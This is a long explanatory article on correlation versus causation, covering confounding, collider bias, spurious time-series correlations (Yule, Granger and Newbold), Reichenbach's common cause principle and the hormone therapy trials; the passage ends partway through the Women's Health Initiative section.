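# Correlation and causation: how experiments and debugging find the real cause

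## Correlation, cause and the ways they come apart

Two things correlate when they tend to vary together. Heavier cars tend to burn more fuel, and people who own more bookshelves may well have healthier gums. One thing causes another when changing the first would change the second. Taking weight out of a car saves fuel; taking away someone's bookshelves does nothing to their gums. The bookshelves belong to Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), who invent a study of them in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*. Richer and better-educated people buy more books and also look after their teeth better, so the pattern would survive any number of repetitions without a single bookshelf protecting a single tooth. (Association is another word for correlation, with the same meaning.)

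The difference between correlation and cause matters more for some decisions than for others. In *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion*, Barrowman (2014) describes a car model with a high accident rate. An insurer can charge its owners more without knowing whether the car flips over easily or appeals to reckless drivers. A regulator who wants fewer accidents does need to know, because banning the model only helps if the car itself causes the accidents.

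Statisticians were slow to accept causation as a subject of study. Karl Pearson, who invented the correlation coefficient, dismissed it in 1911 as a "fetish". That began to change in the 1920s, when the geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of arrows between variables, Jerzy Neyman compared what the same plot of land would yield under different treatments, and Ronald Fisher started assigning treatments to plots at random.

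### What the correlation coefficient measures

For pairs of measurements $(x_i, y_i)$ with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

A pair adds to the numerator when both values are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other is below. Dividing by the denominator scales the total so that r runs from −1 to 1.

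Ding (2023) writes in *A First Course in Causal Inference* that r measures linear dependence, meaning how closely the points follow a straight line. It can therefore miss a relationship that isn't linear. If x takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and y is the square of x, then x determines y completely, but r is zero. r also doesn't measure the steepness of the line, and it has no direction, so swapping x and y leaves it unchanged. A single bad data point can change r greatly. Rafalab's *Association Is Not Causation*, a chapter of a Harvard data science textbook, simulates 100 pairs of unrelated measurements in which someone forgot to rescale one pair. r is 0.988 with that pair in the data and −0.04 without it.

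*Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, points out that a doctor can sensibly ask whether a ventilator would help one particular patient. Nobody can compute a correlation from one patient, so a causal question can't just be a stronger version of a correlational question.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Most experimenters use an interventionist definition of cause, in which X causes Y if setting X to a different value from outside, with nothing else interfering, would change Y or its probability. A barometer shows why X has to be set and not just observed. Low air pressure moves the needle down and also brings storms, so seeing the needle drop is a reason to expect bad weather. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't make a storm more likely, so the needle's movement doesn't cause the storm.

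The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x. If X is a barometer reading and Y is a storm, the first probability differs from the ordinary chance of a storm, while the second equals it because setting the reading doesn't affect the weather.

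Not every deliberate act counts as an intervention. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match will still find that the needle's reading predicts storms. A doctor who hands out an inert pill may find that patients recover because they expect to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* rules out such cases by setting conditions on any intervention used to test whether X causes Y. The intervention must completely replace X's usual causes. It must not affect Y except through X, share a cause with Y, or change Y's other causes.

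Critics object that this definition is circular because it defines "cause" using "intervention", which is itself a kind of causing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the definition can't reduce causation to something non-causal, but argues that the circularity is harmless. Judging whether a coin toss properly set a patient's dose requires knowing how coins and doses work, but not whether the dose cures anything. That seems enough for anyone who wants to find causes, though not for a philosopher who wants to define causation without using causal ideas.

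The definition also does not require that anyone be able to intervene. The moon causes the tides because moving it would change them, even though nobody can move it. When people can intervene, they often do so without calling it that. For example, a programmer who undoes one change to a faulty program and runs it again is setting X to see what happens to Y.

### Three arrangements of arrows

Researchers draw their causal assumptions as diagrams in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. Where there is no arrow, they assume no direct influence. The standard kind of diagram is a directed acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Diagrams with three variables are enough to show most of the errors in inferring cause from correlation.

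In a **chain**, X → M → Y, X affects Y through M. In 1973, six departments at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. Within departments, according to Rafalab, the gap mostly vanishes, and the largest remaining gap favours women, with 82% of women admitted against 62% of men. Women had sent far fewer applications than men to the two departments that were easiest to get into. Department choice doesn't influence an applicant's sex, so the diagram looks more like the chain sex → department → admission, although Rafalab calls department choice a confounder. Comparing men and women within departments removes whatever part of the gap runs through department choice. That makes it the right comparison for testing whether admissions committees favoured men, but not for explaining why fewer women got in.

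In a **common cause**, X ← Z → Y, Z influences both X and Y, which makes them correlate. For example, a drop in air pressure lowers the barometer reading and makes a storm more likely. The correlation between X and Y disappears when we compare only cases with the same value of Z.

In a **common effect**, X → C ← Y, both X and Y influence C. C is called a collider because two arrowheads meet there. Even if X and Y are unrelated, they correlate when we compare only cases with the same value of C.

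### Where misleading correlations come from

**Confounding** occurs when an overlooked factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. A 1999 study in *Nature* found that children who had slept with a night light before the age of two were more likely to be short-sighted. Other researchers then found that short-sighted parents were more likely to leave a light on. Barrowman interprets this to mean that the parents may be the confounder, influencing both the use of a night light and, through their genes, the child's eyesight.

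**Reverse causation** occurs when the supposed effect is actually the cause. Pupils with tutors score lower than pupils without them, most likely because low scores lead parents to hire tutors. A *New York Times* opinion piece presented it as surprising that children whose parents regularly helped with homework usually did worse. Rafalab thinks the parents very likely helped because their children were already doing badly.

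A **spurious correlation**, in the narrow sense, is one with no causal connection behind it, though some people also use the term for confounding. Anyone who looks at enough pairs of variables will find one by chance. Rafalab generated a million pairs of unrelated variables, with 25 observations each, and picked out the strongest correlation. It had r = 0.82 and a p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if only chance were at work) of about five in ten million. That would be strong evidence against chance for a single pair chosen in advance, but it is about what one should expect for the best of a million. Even without such a search, two quantities can correlate because each drifts over the years for unrelated reasons.

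**Selection effects** arise when we look only at cases selected by something that both variables affect. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a college. Half have academic talent, half have athletic talent, and the two talents are unrelated, so 250 applicants have both, 250 have only academic talent, 250 have only athletic talent and 250 have neither. The college admits everyone with at least one talent. Of the 500 admitted students with academic talent, half also have athletic talent. All 250 without academic talent have athletic talent, because the college would not have admitted them otherwise. Admission didn't change anyone's abilities, but the correlation between the talents is zero among applicants and −0.5 among admitted students.

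### A supplement that does nothing

In a hypothetical example of confounding, a supplement has no effect on anyone. Among 1,000 health-conscious people, 80% take it and 5% fall ill during the year. Among another 1,000 people who care less about their health, 20% take it and 15% fall ill.

| Group | People | Fall ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-conscious, takes it | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Health-conscious, does not | 200 | 10 | 5% |
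| Others, take it | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Others, do not | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| All takers | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| All non-takers | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

The takers fall ill about half as often as the non-takers, at 7% compared with 13%. The counts are accurate, and the difference isn't due to chance, since two million people with the same habits would show the same rates. The correlation is also useful for prediction. Someone who learns that a stranger takes the supplement should lower their estimate of the stranger's risk from 10% to 7%, because the stranger is probably health-conscious.

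If all 2,000 people were given the supplement, 10% would fall ill, the same as if nobody took it, because half of them are health-conscious and have a 5% illness rate, and the other half have a 15% rate. In Pearl's notation, P(ill | takes it) is 7% and P(ill | do(takes it)) is 10%. Both figures are weighted averages of 5% and 15%. The first uses the shares of health-conscious and other people among those who choose to take the supplement (80% and 20%), and the second uses their shares in the whole population (50% and 50%).

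A general formula covers the gap between the two comparisons. Give each person two potential outcomes: Y(1), what happens to them with the treatment, and Y(0), what happens without it. Only one of the two ever comes about. Let D be 1 for the people who take the treatment and 0 for the rest, and let E stand for an average. Then

$$E[Y\mid D=1]-E[Y\mid D=0]=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]}_{\text{effect on the treated}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]}_{\text{difference without treatment}}$$

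To prove this, we subtract the average outcome the treated would have had without treatment from the left-hand side and add it back. The observed difference then equals the effect on the treated plus the difference the groups would have shown if nobody had been treated. For the supplement, the first term is zero and the second is 7% minus 13%, so the people who took it would have had the same six-point advantage without it.

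If the supplement were mildly harmful and added two percentage points to the risk of everyone who takes it, the takers' rate would rise to 9%, still below the non-takers' 13%. The supplement would look protective because the observed difference of −4 points combines +2 from the harm with −6 from the kind of people who take supplements. Doctors encountered a version of this problem with hormone therapy after the menopause, which women had not taken up at random.

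*Design-Based Uncertainty for Quasi-Experiments* (2020) writes the second term as a constant times the covariance between each person's probability of treatment and their outcome without it. (Covariance is the average of the products in the top line of r.) In the example, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which are 0.3 above and below their average, and the untreated risks are 5% and 15%, which are five points below and above theirs. The covariance is therefore −0.015. With equal numbers of takers and non-takers, the constant is 4, and 4 × −0.015 is −0.06, the missing six points. A trait therefore biases the comparison only if it is related to both the probability of treatment and the untreated outcome. If health-conscious people took the supplement no more often than anyone else, or fell ill no less often without it, the term would be zero.

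### What random assignment does

A coin toss gives everyone the same probability of treatment, so that probability can't covary with anything, and the second term is zero on average. If a coin toss decides who gets the supplement, the two groups should contain about the same number of health-conscious people, and both have an expected illness rate of 10%. The experimenter doesn't need to measure health-consciousness or even know that it matters. No other method deals with unknown confounders so easily, which is why medicine values randomised controlled trials so highly.

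Randomization is older than those trials. Barrowman traces it to 1884, when the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his assistant Joseph Jastrow used a shuffled pack of cards to order the trials in an experiment on how well people can tell two weights apart. Fisher made it standard in agriculture, where farmers can't fully control how soil varies across a field. Austin Bradford Hill brought it into medicine in the late 1940s with a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis.

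The guarantee holds on average, not in every trial. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states that if every way of choosing the treated group is equally likely, the difference between the group averages, averaged over all possible choices, equals the true average effect. Any one trial uses only one of those choices, and it may be an unlucky one. If we split the 2,000 people at random into two groups of 1,000, their illness rates will typically differ by about a percentage point (the standard deviation of the difference is 1.3 points). A six-point gap would be extraordinary. In a trial of 20 people, two of whom will fall ill whatever they take, 47% of random splits put both in the same group of ten, so that one group shows 20% illness and the other none.

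As Bashir and colleagues stress, this kind of error shrinks as a trial grows, because it comes from chance imbalances. A larger sample doesn't remove the bias that arises when people choose their own supplements, so recording another million of them would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

A trial can also lose the advantage of random assignment after the coin toss. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) lists the conditions for keeping it. Staff and patients must not be able to foresee or influence who gets which treatment, people must not drop out of one group for different reasons than the other, and the analysis must count everyone in the group that chance assigned them to. The last rule counts people as treated even if they never swallowed a pill. This matters because, if mostly health-conscious people in the supplement trial take what they receive, comparing them with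 everyone else brings the confounder back. Bashir and colleagues point out that a trial that keeps to the assigned groups measures the effect of being offered the treatment, which may be smaller than the effect of taking it.

### What to adjust for

Randomising is often unethical, too slow or impossible. The usual substitute is to adjust, which means comparing cases that share the same value of a third variable and then averaging the comparisons. In the supplement table, this removes all of the confounding. Takers and non-takers both have a 5% rate among the health-conscious and a 15% rate among the others, so the adjusted difference is zero. Adjusting for a confounder helps because it blocks the path from treatment back through the common cause to the outcome.

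With real data, adjustment can reverse a result. Ding reanalyses well-known records from a job training programme. In a plain comparison, the trainees earn $8,506 less than the others. After adjustment for all the recorded background variables, they earn $1,068 more. That estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of $554, and it depends on which variables were recorded. If the supplement study had not recorded health-consciousness, adjustment could not have recovered the supplement's zero effect.

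Adjusting for every available variable can introduce bias, because some of those variables may be common effects of the two being studied. In the college example, adjusting for admission means comparing admitted students only with each other, which is what created the false correlation. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, works through a regression in which X has a true effect of 0.20 on Z and both influence Y. The estimated effect is 0.20 when Y is left out of the regression and −0.19 when it is included.

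Several epidemiological studies reported that women who smoked more had a lower risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. *Regression and Causality* (2020) attributes this to the regressions adjusting for a common effect of smoking and an unmeasured cause of the disease, which created a link between the two. The way a study recruits participants can distort associations in the same way, even without a regression. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues argue in *Collider scope* (2017) that this threatens large health studies whose volunteers differ from the general public. Researchers often accept that such samples misstate how common a disease is but assume that the associations within them are sound. That assumption fails if both the exposure and the disease affect who volunteers or who stays in the study.

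The data alone can't show whether a variable is a confounder or is affected by the treatment. Barrowman shows this with two examples that use the same numbers. In both, treated patients recover more often overall, but less often within each of two subgroups (a reversal known as Simpson's paradox). If the subgroups are men and women, and sex influences both who gets treated and who recovers, then sex is a confounder, the subgroup figures are right and the treatment doesn't help. If the subgroups are patients with high and low blood pressure a week into treatment, the treatment may have moved people from one subgroup to the other, in which case the overall figures are right. Choosing between the figures requires knowing that a drug can change a patient's blood pressure but not their sex.

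### Causes that leave no correlation

A missing correlation can also mislead. The standard example, often credited to the economist Milton Friedman, is a thermostat.

Suppose that each litre of oil a furnace burns per hour keeps a house ten degrees warmer than the air outside, and that a thermostat holds the rooms at 20 °C. The furnace burns one litre an hour when it is 10 °C outside and two when it is 0 °C. Oil use changes with the weather while the room temperature stays the same, so someone with a log of both might wrongly conclude that oil doesn't affect warmth. (If the room temperature were perfectly constant, r would be undefined, because its formula would divide by zero. Real room temperatures vary by a fraction of a degree, and r comes out near zero.) Oil use does correlate almost perfectly with the outside temperature, which it can't influence.

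Setting the furnace by hand reveals the cause. Burning two litres an hour on the 10 °C day would heat the rooms to 30 °C. Causal Inference: The Mixtape makes the same point with a sailor who moves the rudder to cancel each gust, so the boat runs straight and the rudder seems to do nothing. If she set the rudder by rolling dice instead, the boat would zigzag and its direction would correlate with the rudder's position. The example is a reply to a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which asserts that causation implies correlation. That is true when the sailor rolls dice, but not when she steers to cancel the gusts.

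One might suspect that the example depends on implausibly perfect control. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, tested this on a simulated controller that obeys two equations:

$$\frac{dO}{dt}=k(R-P),\qquad P=O+D$$

In thermostat terms, P is the room temperature, R the temperature on the dial, O the heating and D the weather. The controller doesn't sense the weather. It raises the heating while the room is too cold and lowers it while the room is too warm, and k sets how fast. Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds with R fixed and D varying at random. The correlation was 0.002 between heating and room temperature, which act on each other directly, and −0.999 between heating and weather, which have no direct connection. Repeated runs changed only the third decimal place, and a moderate delay between heating and its effect made little difference.

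The result counts against faithfulness, a common assumption in software that works out arrow diagrams from data. Faithfulness amounts to "no causation without correlation". Its defenders argue that two influences could cancel exactly only through a freakish coincidence in their strengths. That is a fair argument when the strengths are unrelated, but a thermostat doesn't depend on coincidence, because it keeps adjusting the heating as the weather changes until the cancellation is nearly exact. Collecting more data doesn't change the correlation. Kennaway adds that such controllers are common in living things as well as in machines, and gives the example of body temperature in mammals.

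Experiments need care too. If you light a candle beside a thermostat, the rest of the house gets colder, because the thermostat senses the warmth and cuts the furnace back. An experimenter who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a way that candles chill rooms. Kennaway recommends treating such surprises as clues. When something that clearly should change a quantity doesn't, the experimenter should look for whatever else changed at the same time in the opposite direction.

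## Church marriages and mortality: correlations between unrelated trends

Two quantities that drift over time can correlate almost perfectly even when no cause connects them. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), the British statistician Udny Yule illustrated this with English records for 1866 to 1911. The Church of England's share of all marriages fell steadily over that period, and the death rate also fell, though more unevenly. The correlation between them was 0.9512.

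Yule imagined an enthusiast arguing that scientific progress was a common cause of both trends, because it led fewer people to marry in church and helped people live longer. Yule himself thought the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense" and would vanish if anyone could watch the two series for long enough. The records can't prove him right, since some slow social change may have affected both. But he could show that an r of 0.95 is poor evidence for any such explanation, because unrelated series that drift can easily have a correlation that high.

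### Why the significance test fails

A significance test compares r with the correlations that unrelated variables would produce by chance. For n independent pairs of observations, those chance correlations centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.147 for 46 years. Yule's r is 6.45 times as large, so the odds against getting it by chance would be many millions to one.

The formula assumes that one year's value doesn't help predict the next year's, which is far from true of either of Yule's series. In the first half of the period, only one annual death rate was below the average for the whole period, and in the second half only five were above it.

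If the first of ten values in a sample is 1,000 units above the sample's average and the values are independent, the other nine will each be 111 below it on average, with no tendency to rise or fall. If each value is instead the previous one plus a random step, Yule calculated that the second will on average be 684 above, the third 404 above, and so on down to 579 below for the tenth. The sample therefore tends to fall from start to finish. Two samples with trends like this have a strong correlation, which is positive if they move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions.

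Statisticians call a series built like this a random walk:

$$X_t = X_{t-1} + a_t$$

where the steps $a_t$ are independent and average zero.

Yule tested his reasoning by hand, mostly with playing cards. Black cards counted as positive, red as negative and tens as zero, and he shuffled after every draw. For the random walks in the table below, he drew numbered counters from a bag. He made three kinds of series and calculated 600 correlations for each kind, each from ten pairs of values. With ten independent pairs, a correlation beyond about ±0.63 is significant at the usual 5% level.

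| How the series were made | r beyond ±0.6 | r beyond ±0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 6% | 1% |
| Running totals of draws (random walks) | 32% | 12% |
| Running totals whose steps also carry over | 78% | 58% |

In the last kind, each step was the sum of eleven draws, ten of them shared with the step before, so a rise tended to follow a rise. The most common values of r were then near −1 and +1, even though the series were unrelated. Yule offered this as a tentative answer to the question in his title, but admitted that the jagged death rate didn't quite fit any of his three kinds.

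### Granger and Newbold's simulation

Economists went on publishing regressions with this flaw for decades. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how badly it could mislead them. They generated two independent random walks of 50 values each, fitted a straight line predicting one from the other, and repeated this 100 times. For each line they calculated the t-statistic, the slope divided by its estimated standard error. Researchers usually treat a t-statistic beyond about ±2 as significant at the 5% level.

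The average size of the t-statistic was 4.5, but it would have been 0.8 if the test had worked. Granger and Newbold calculated that keeping false positives at 5% would require a cut-off of 11.2 instead of 2. In a second set of 100 regressions with the same design, 76 gave a significant result. Adding more unrelated random walks as predictors increased that number, to 96 out of 100 with five predictors.

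Many real series carry over only part of each value. If both series keep a fraction φ of the previous value and add a random step, a formula that Granger and Newbold take from the statistician Maurice Kendall gives the approximate variance of r:

$$\operatorname{var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

With 20 observations, the variance is 0.05 when φ = 0 and 0.48 when φ = 0.9, nearly ten times as large. More data still reduces the variance, because n is in the denominator. But the formula stops being valid as φ approaches 1, the value for a random walk.

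More data doesn't help with random walks. As *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) explains, r remains spread between −1 and 1 however long the walks are. A walk of 5,000 steps, scaled to fit the same sheet of paper as one of 50, has the same kind of long rises and falls. But the test compares r with 1/√n, which shrinks as the walks get longer. Giles (2015) describes a 1986 proof by Peter Phillips that the t-statistic grows without limit as the series get longer, so almost any two unrelated random walks will eventually pass the test.

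Replacing r with a measure that can detect curved relationships does not help either. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) finds the same problem with distance correlation, which is one such measure.

A low Durbin-Watson statistic is a warning sign, though. Most regression software reports this statistic, which is about 2 when a regression's errors are unrelated from one year to the next and close to 0 when each error resembles the last. It averaged 0.32 when Granger and Newbold regressed one random walk on another. They had come across an equation in which the predictors accounted for 99% of the variation and the statistic was 0.093. They advised concluding from such a low value that the equation is wrong, however well it fits.

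### Comparing changes

The step from one value of a random walk to the next is $a_t$, and the steps are independent. So a researcher can subtract each year's value from the next year's, which statisticians call differencing, and correlate the changes. For Yule's records, this would test whether church marriages fell unusually fast in the same years as deaths did.

When Granger and Newbold did this to their random walks, the false positives with one predictor dropped from 76% to 8%, which is close enough to the intended 5% for 100 runs. They also cite a study that predicted British consumer spending from 1947 to 1962 from the money supply and autonomous expenditure, which is spending that doesn't depend on current income. The adjusted R² (the share of variation the predictors account for, with a penalty for using more of them) was 0.99 for the original values but −0.03 for the changes, meaning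 the predictors accounted for none of the variation in the changes. Fifteen or so annual changes are too few to show that the predictors have no effect on consumption, but the 0.99 was clearly no evidence that they do.

Differencing works this well only if the changes are independent. Suppose a series is a random walk plus fresh noise each year, such as measurement error. A reading that is too high makes this year's change too large and next year's too small, so consecutive changes are correlated. With series like these, Granger and Newbold's test on changes still gave false positives about twice as often as it should have. Yule's third kind of series is harder to fix because its changes also drift.

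Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, raises a similar objection to the correlation of 0.88 that Rahmstorf (2007) reported between global temperature and the rate of sea-level rise. Rahmstorf gave a p-value of 1.6 in a hundred million, but both quantities were trending, so it is unclear what the p-value means. The fact that water expands and ice melts when heated is a much better reason to think that warming raises the sea level.

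Differencing can also remove the evidence of a real connection. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* describes a drunk who wanders at random while a sober friend follows to keep him safe. Each seems to follow a random walk when seen alone, but the distance between them never gets very large. Someone who studied only their individual steps could easily miss this sign that they are together. Economists call two series cointegrated if each wanders but some fixed combination of them, such as the gap between them, keeps returning to a stable level.

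Johansen finds this pattern in Australian and American interest rates from 1972 to 1991. The gap between them stayed near three percentage points. When it departed from that level, the Australian rate closed about 17% of the deviation per quarter, other influences aside, while the American rate showed no clear response. Johansen concludes that the American rate was driving the Australian one. A correlation coefficient could not show this, although something that moved American rates first and Australian rates later might produce the same pattern.

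Differencing, which means comparing yearly changes instead of levels, does not remove confounding. If harsh winters raise both deaths and coal sales, the yearly changes in the two will still correlate. Granger and Newbold recommended differencing as a rule for smooth economic series, and suggested analysing both the levels and the changes before interpreting either.

### Half a million pairs

Yule's problem can arise with a single pair of series chosen in advance. Running many tests creates a separate problem, even when each test works properly. Among 1,000 variables there are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. If no pair has a real link, each still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a significance threshold of 0.001, so about 500 will pass.

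One response is to divide the p-value threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each pair would need a p-value under about one in ten million. Rafalab's strongest correlation among a million unrelated pairs, with a p-value of five in ten million, would fail the equivalent test. But many real links would also fail because they are too weak to produce such a low p-value.

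Fresh data is often a better filter. If a researcher takes the 500 pairs that passed and tests them at 0.001 on new observations, an average of only about 0.5 pairs should pass again by chance, while a strong real link should pass both times. For example, in all 16 US presidential elections from 1940 to 2000, the result of a Washington Redskins football game shortly before the vote matched whether the president's party kept the White House. Sixteen coin tosses would match all 16 outcomes about once in 65,536 attempts, which is not very impressive when there are so many teams, games and statistics to search through. The pattern, which a sports statistics company noticed in 2000, failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016.

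The researcher can also specify the hypothesis before looking at the data, including the direction of the effect, the years to use and the test to apply. The researcher then runs only one test, so its p-value has its usual meaning. Someone who tries six starting years and reports the best result has run six tests, even with only two variables.

None of this solves Yule's problem. The steps of a random walk are independent, so what two walks do in a later stretch doesn't depend on how they moved in the first. At Granger and Newbold's rate, the later stretch has a 76% chance of giving a significant result, and half of those results will have the same sign as the first one, so 38% of the false findings would appear to replicate. The two problems can also compound each other. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2003) simulated an analyst searching 500 randomly chosen series for predictors of stock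 returns, and stress that the results depend heavily on how much each series carries over from month to month.

### Venetian sea levels and British bread prices

Philosophers have argued over what such correlations imply about causation in general. The starting point is a principle that Hans Reichenbach proposed in a book published in 1956, after his death. Suppose that A and B happen together more often than they would if they were independent:

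$$P(A \text{ and } B) > P(A)\,P(B)$$

Reichenbach held that if two events A and B are correlated, then either A causes B, B causes A, or they have a common cause C. In the last case, C must make both A and B more likely, and A and B must be independent once we know whether C happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants, which serve them tainted food one day in ten. Each has an 80% chance of falling ill if the food is tainted and a 10% chance if it isn't, so each is ill on 17% of days. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of days, but both are ill on 7.3%. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other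 is.

Elliott Sober's counterexample, which he defends in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), is that the sea in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both been rising for centuries. He supposes that neither affects the other and that nothing drives both. His illustrative figures for eight successive years are:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
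| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The sea level is above its average in half the years, and so is the price of bread. If the two were independent, both would be above average in a quarter of the years. Both are above average in half of them, so they are correlated by Reichenbach's inequality, although we assume they have no common cause.

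A statistician might first correlate the year-to-year changes instead of the levels. That lowers r from 0.99 to 0.47, and the 0.47 results from one coincidence. The sea rose by three units in one year and by one unit in all the others, and that year was among the three (out of seven) in which bread rose by four. Shuffling the years would produce the same overlap 43% of the time. But this doesn't answer Sober, who never claimed that the changes were correlated. Reichenbach's principle applies to any correlation, including the one between the levels.

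The economist Kevin Hoover replied that they don't in the sense that matters, because the table gives frequencies in a sample, whereas the principle concerns probabilities. Frequencies are a good guide to probabilities when each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, but last year's sea level largely determines this year's. Johansen agrees with Hoover and shows how far frequencies can depart from probabilities. If two series each follow a straight-line trend plus random fluctuations, r in the sample approaches 1 or −1 as more years are included, even if the fluctuations are unrelated.

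If we ran history a thousand times and recorded only year 8 of each run, the sea level and the bread price would both be above average every time, provided they always rise as in the table. The probability of each is 1, and the probability of both is 1, which is not greater than 1 × 1. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* notes that the values of such walks at any fixed time are also independent. In both cases, the correlation appears only when the values are compared over time within a single history.

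San Pedro rejects Sober's conclusion without accepting Hoover's argument. In *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, a reassessment that borrows Sober's title, he sees no reason why a single probability model couldn't cover the whole table, and in that model the correlation would be genuine. He cites Daniel Steel, who showed that pooling data from two periods can create a correlation that neither period has by itself. Steel concluded that Sober's case violates the principle as stated, but he thought nobody should apply the principle to trending data.

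San Pedro then looks for a common cause. "The year is later than average" fits perfectly on paper, because both quantities are high in all of the last four years and in none of the first four. But he can't see how a date could cause anything. Yule had the same objection to people who blamed nonsense correlations on "the time-factor". San Pedro concludes that the correlation comes from the way we tabulate the data, and that such correlations need no causal explanation. This saves the principle but narrows it, since we now have to decide which correlations need an explanation before we can use it.

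Sober has established that a correlation in a record of events doesn't guarantee a causal connection, however strong the correlation or long the record. His critics have established that a principle about underlying probabilities could still hold. Their version is harder to use, because historians and economists get only one run of history and must model how each series moves before they can estimate those probabilities. It may also exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so the theatre troupe's sick days are a time series too. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, criticizes attempts to explain the counterexample away or to show that it makes no practical difference, and proposes a different version of the principle.

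## Hormone therapy and heart disease: confounding and the randomised trial

In 2002 a large randomised trial found no protection against heart attacks from hormone therapy, although earlier studies had linked the therapy to fewer of them. That link had looked far more convincing than Yule's link between church weddings and deaths, because it came from comparing individual women, appeared in study after study, and remained after researchers adjusted for the obvious confounders. Epidemiologists needed another six years to explain most of the disagreement between the trial and the earlier studies.

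Doctors have prescribed oestrogen since the 1940s to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of the menopause. Oestrogen alone raises the risk of cancer of the womb lining, so in the late 1970s doctors began adding a progestin, a second hormone that counters this risk, for women who still had a womb. In the 1980s and 1990s, many women were taking hormones to prevent heart disease and brittle bones. Medical societies encouraged this, according to *Comments on FDA Panel on Menopause and Hormone Replacement Therapy for Women* (2025) from the Women's Health Initiative, whose researchers later ran the trial. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

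### The observational evidence

Studies of this kind usually report a relative risk, which is the rate of disease among users divided by the rate among non-users. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, cites a 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies of hormones and coronary heart disease. The relative risk was 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for oestrogen with progestin, so users had about a third less heart disease. Chance was not a believable explanation, because the 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone might have moved the estimates, were both below 1, at 0.65 to 0.75 and 0.53 to 0.84.

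The best-known of these studies was the Nurses' Health Study, which has sent questionnaires to American nurses every two years since 1976. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) followed 70,533 of these nurses after the menopause. Women currently taking hormones had 259 major coronary events in 265,203 person-years (one person-year is one woman followed for one year), or 98 per 100,000 person-years. Women who had never taken them had 662 events in 358,125 person-years, or 185 per 100,000.

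Hormone users were leaner and smoked less, so Grodstein and colleagues adjusted for these differences. The relative risk was 0.54 when adjusted only for age. Adding weight, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol and family history raised it to 0.61. Adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise, which the questionnaires covered only from 1980, raised it to 0.64. The recorded differences between users and non-users therefore accounted for about a fifth of the apparent benefit.

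### The Women's Health Initiative trial

The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme, tested the most common hormone combination on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a womb. Only 7.7% reported earlier cardiovascular disease. Researchers randomly assigned 8,506 women to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 to an identical-looking placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reports that the two groups had almost the same average age (63.2 and 63.3), the same average body mass index (28.5) and the same share of smokers (10.5%). Small chance imbalances remained. For example, 1.1% of the hormone group and 1.5% of the placebo group had previously had bypass surgery or an angioplasty.

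The investigators analysed the trial by **intention to treat**, meaning that they counted every woman in the group that chance assigned her to. This dilutes the estimated effect when women stop taking their tablets. Suppose a drug doubles a 1% risk, but half of the women assigned to it stop on the first day. The drug group's overall risk will be 1.5%, so the measured risk ratio will be 1.5 instead of 2.

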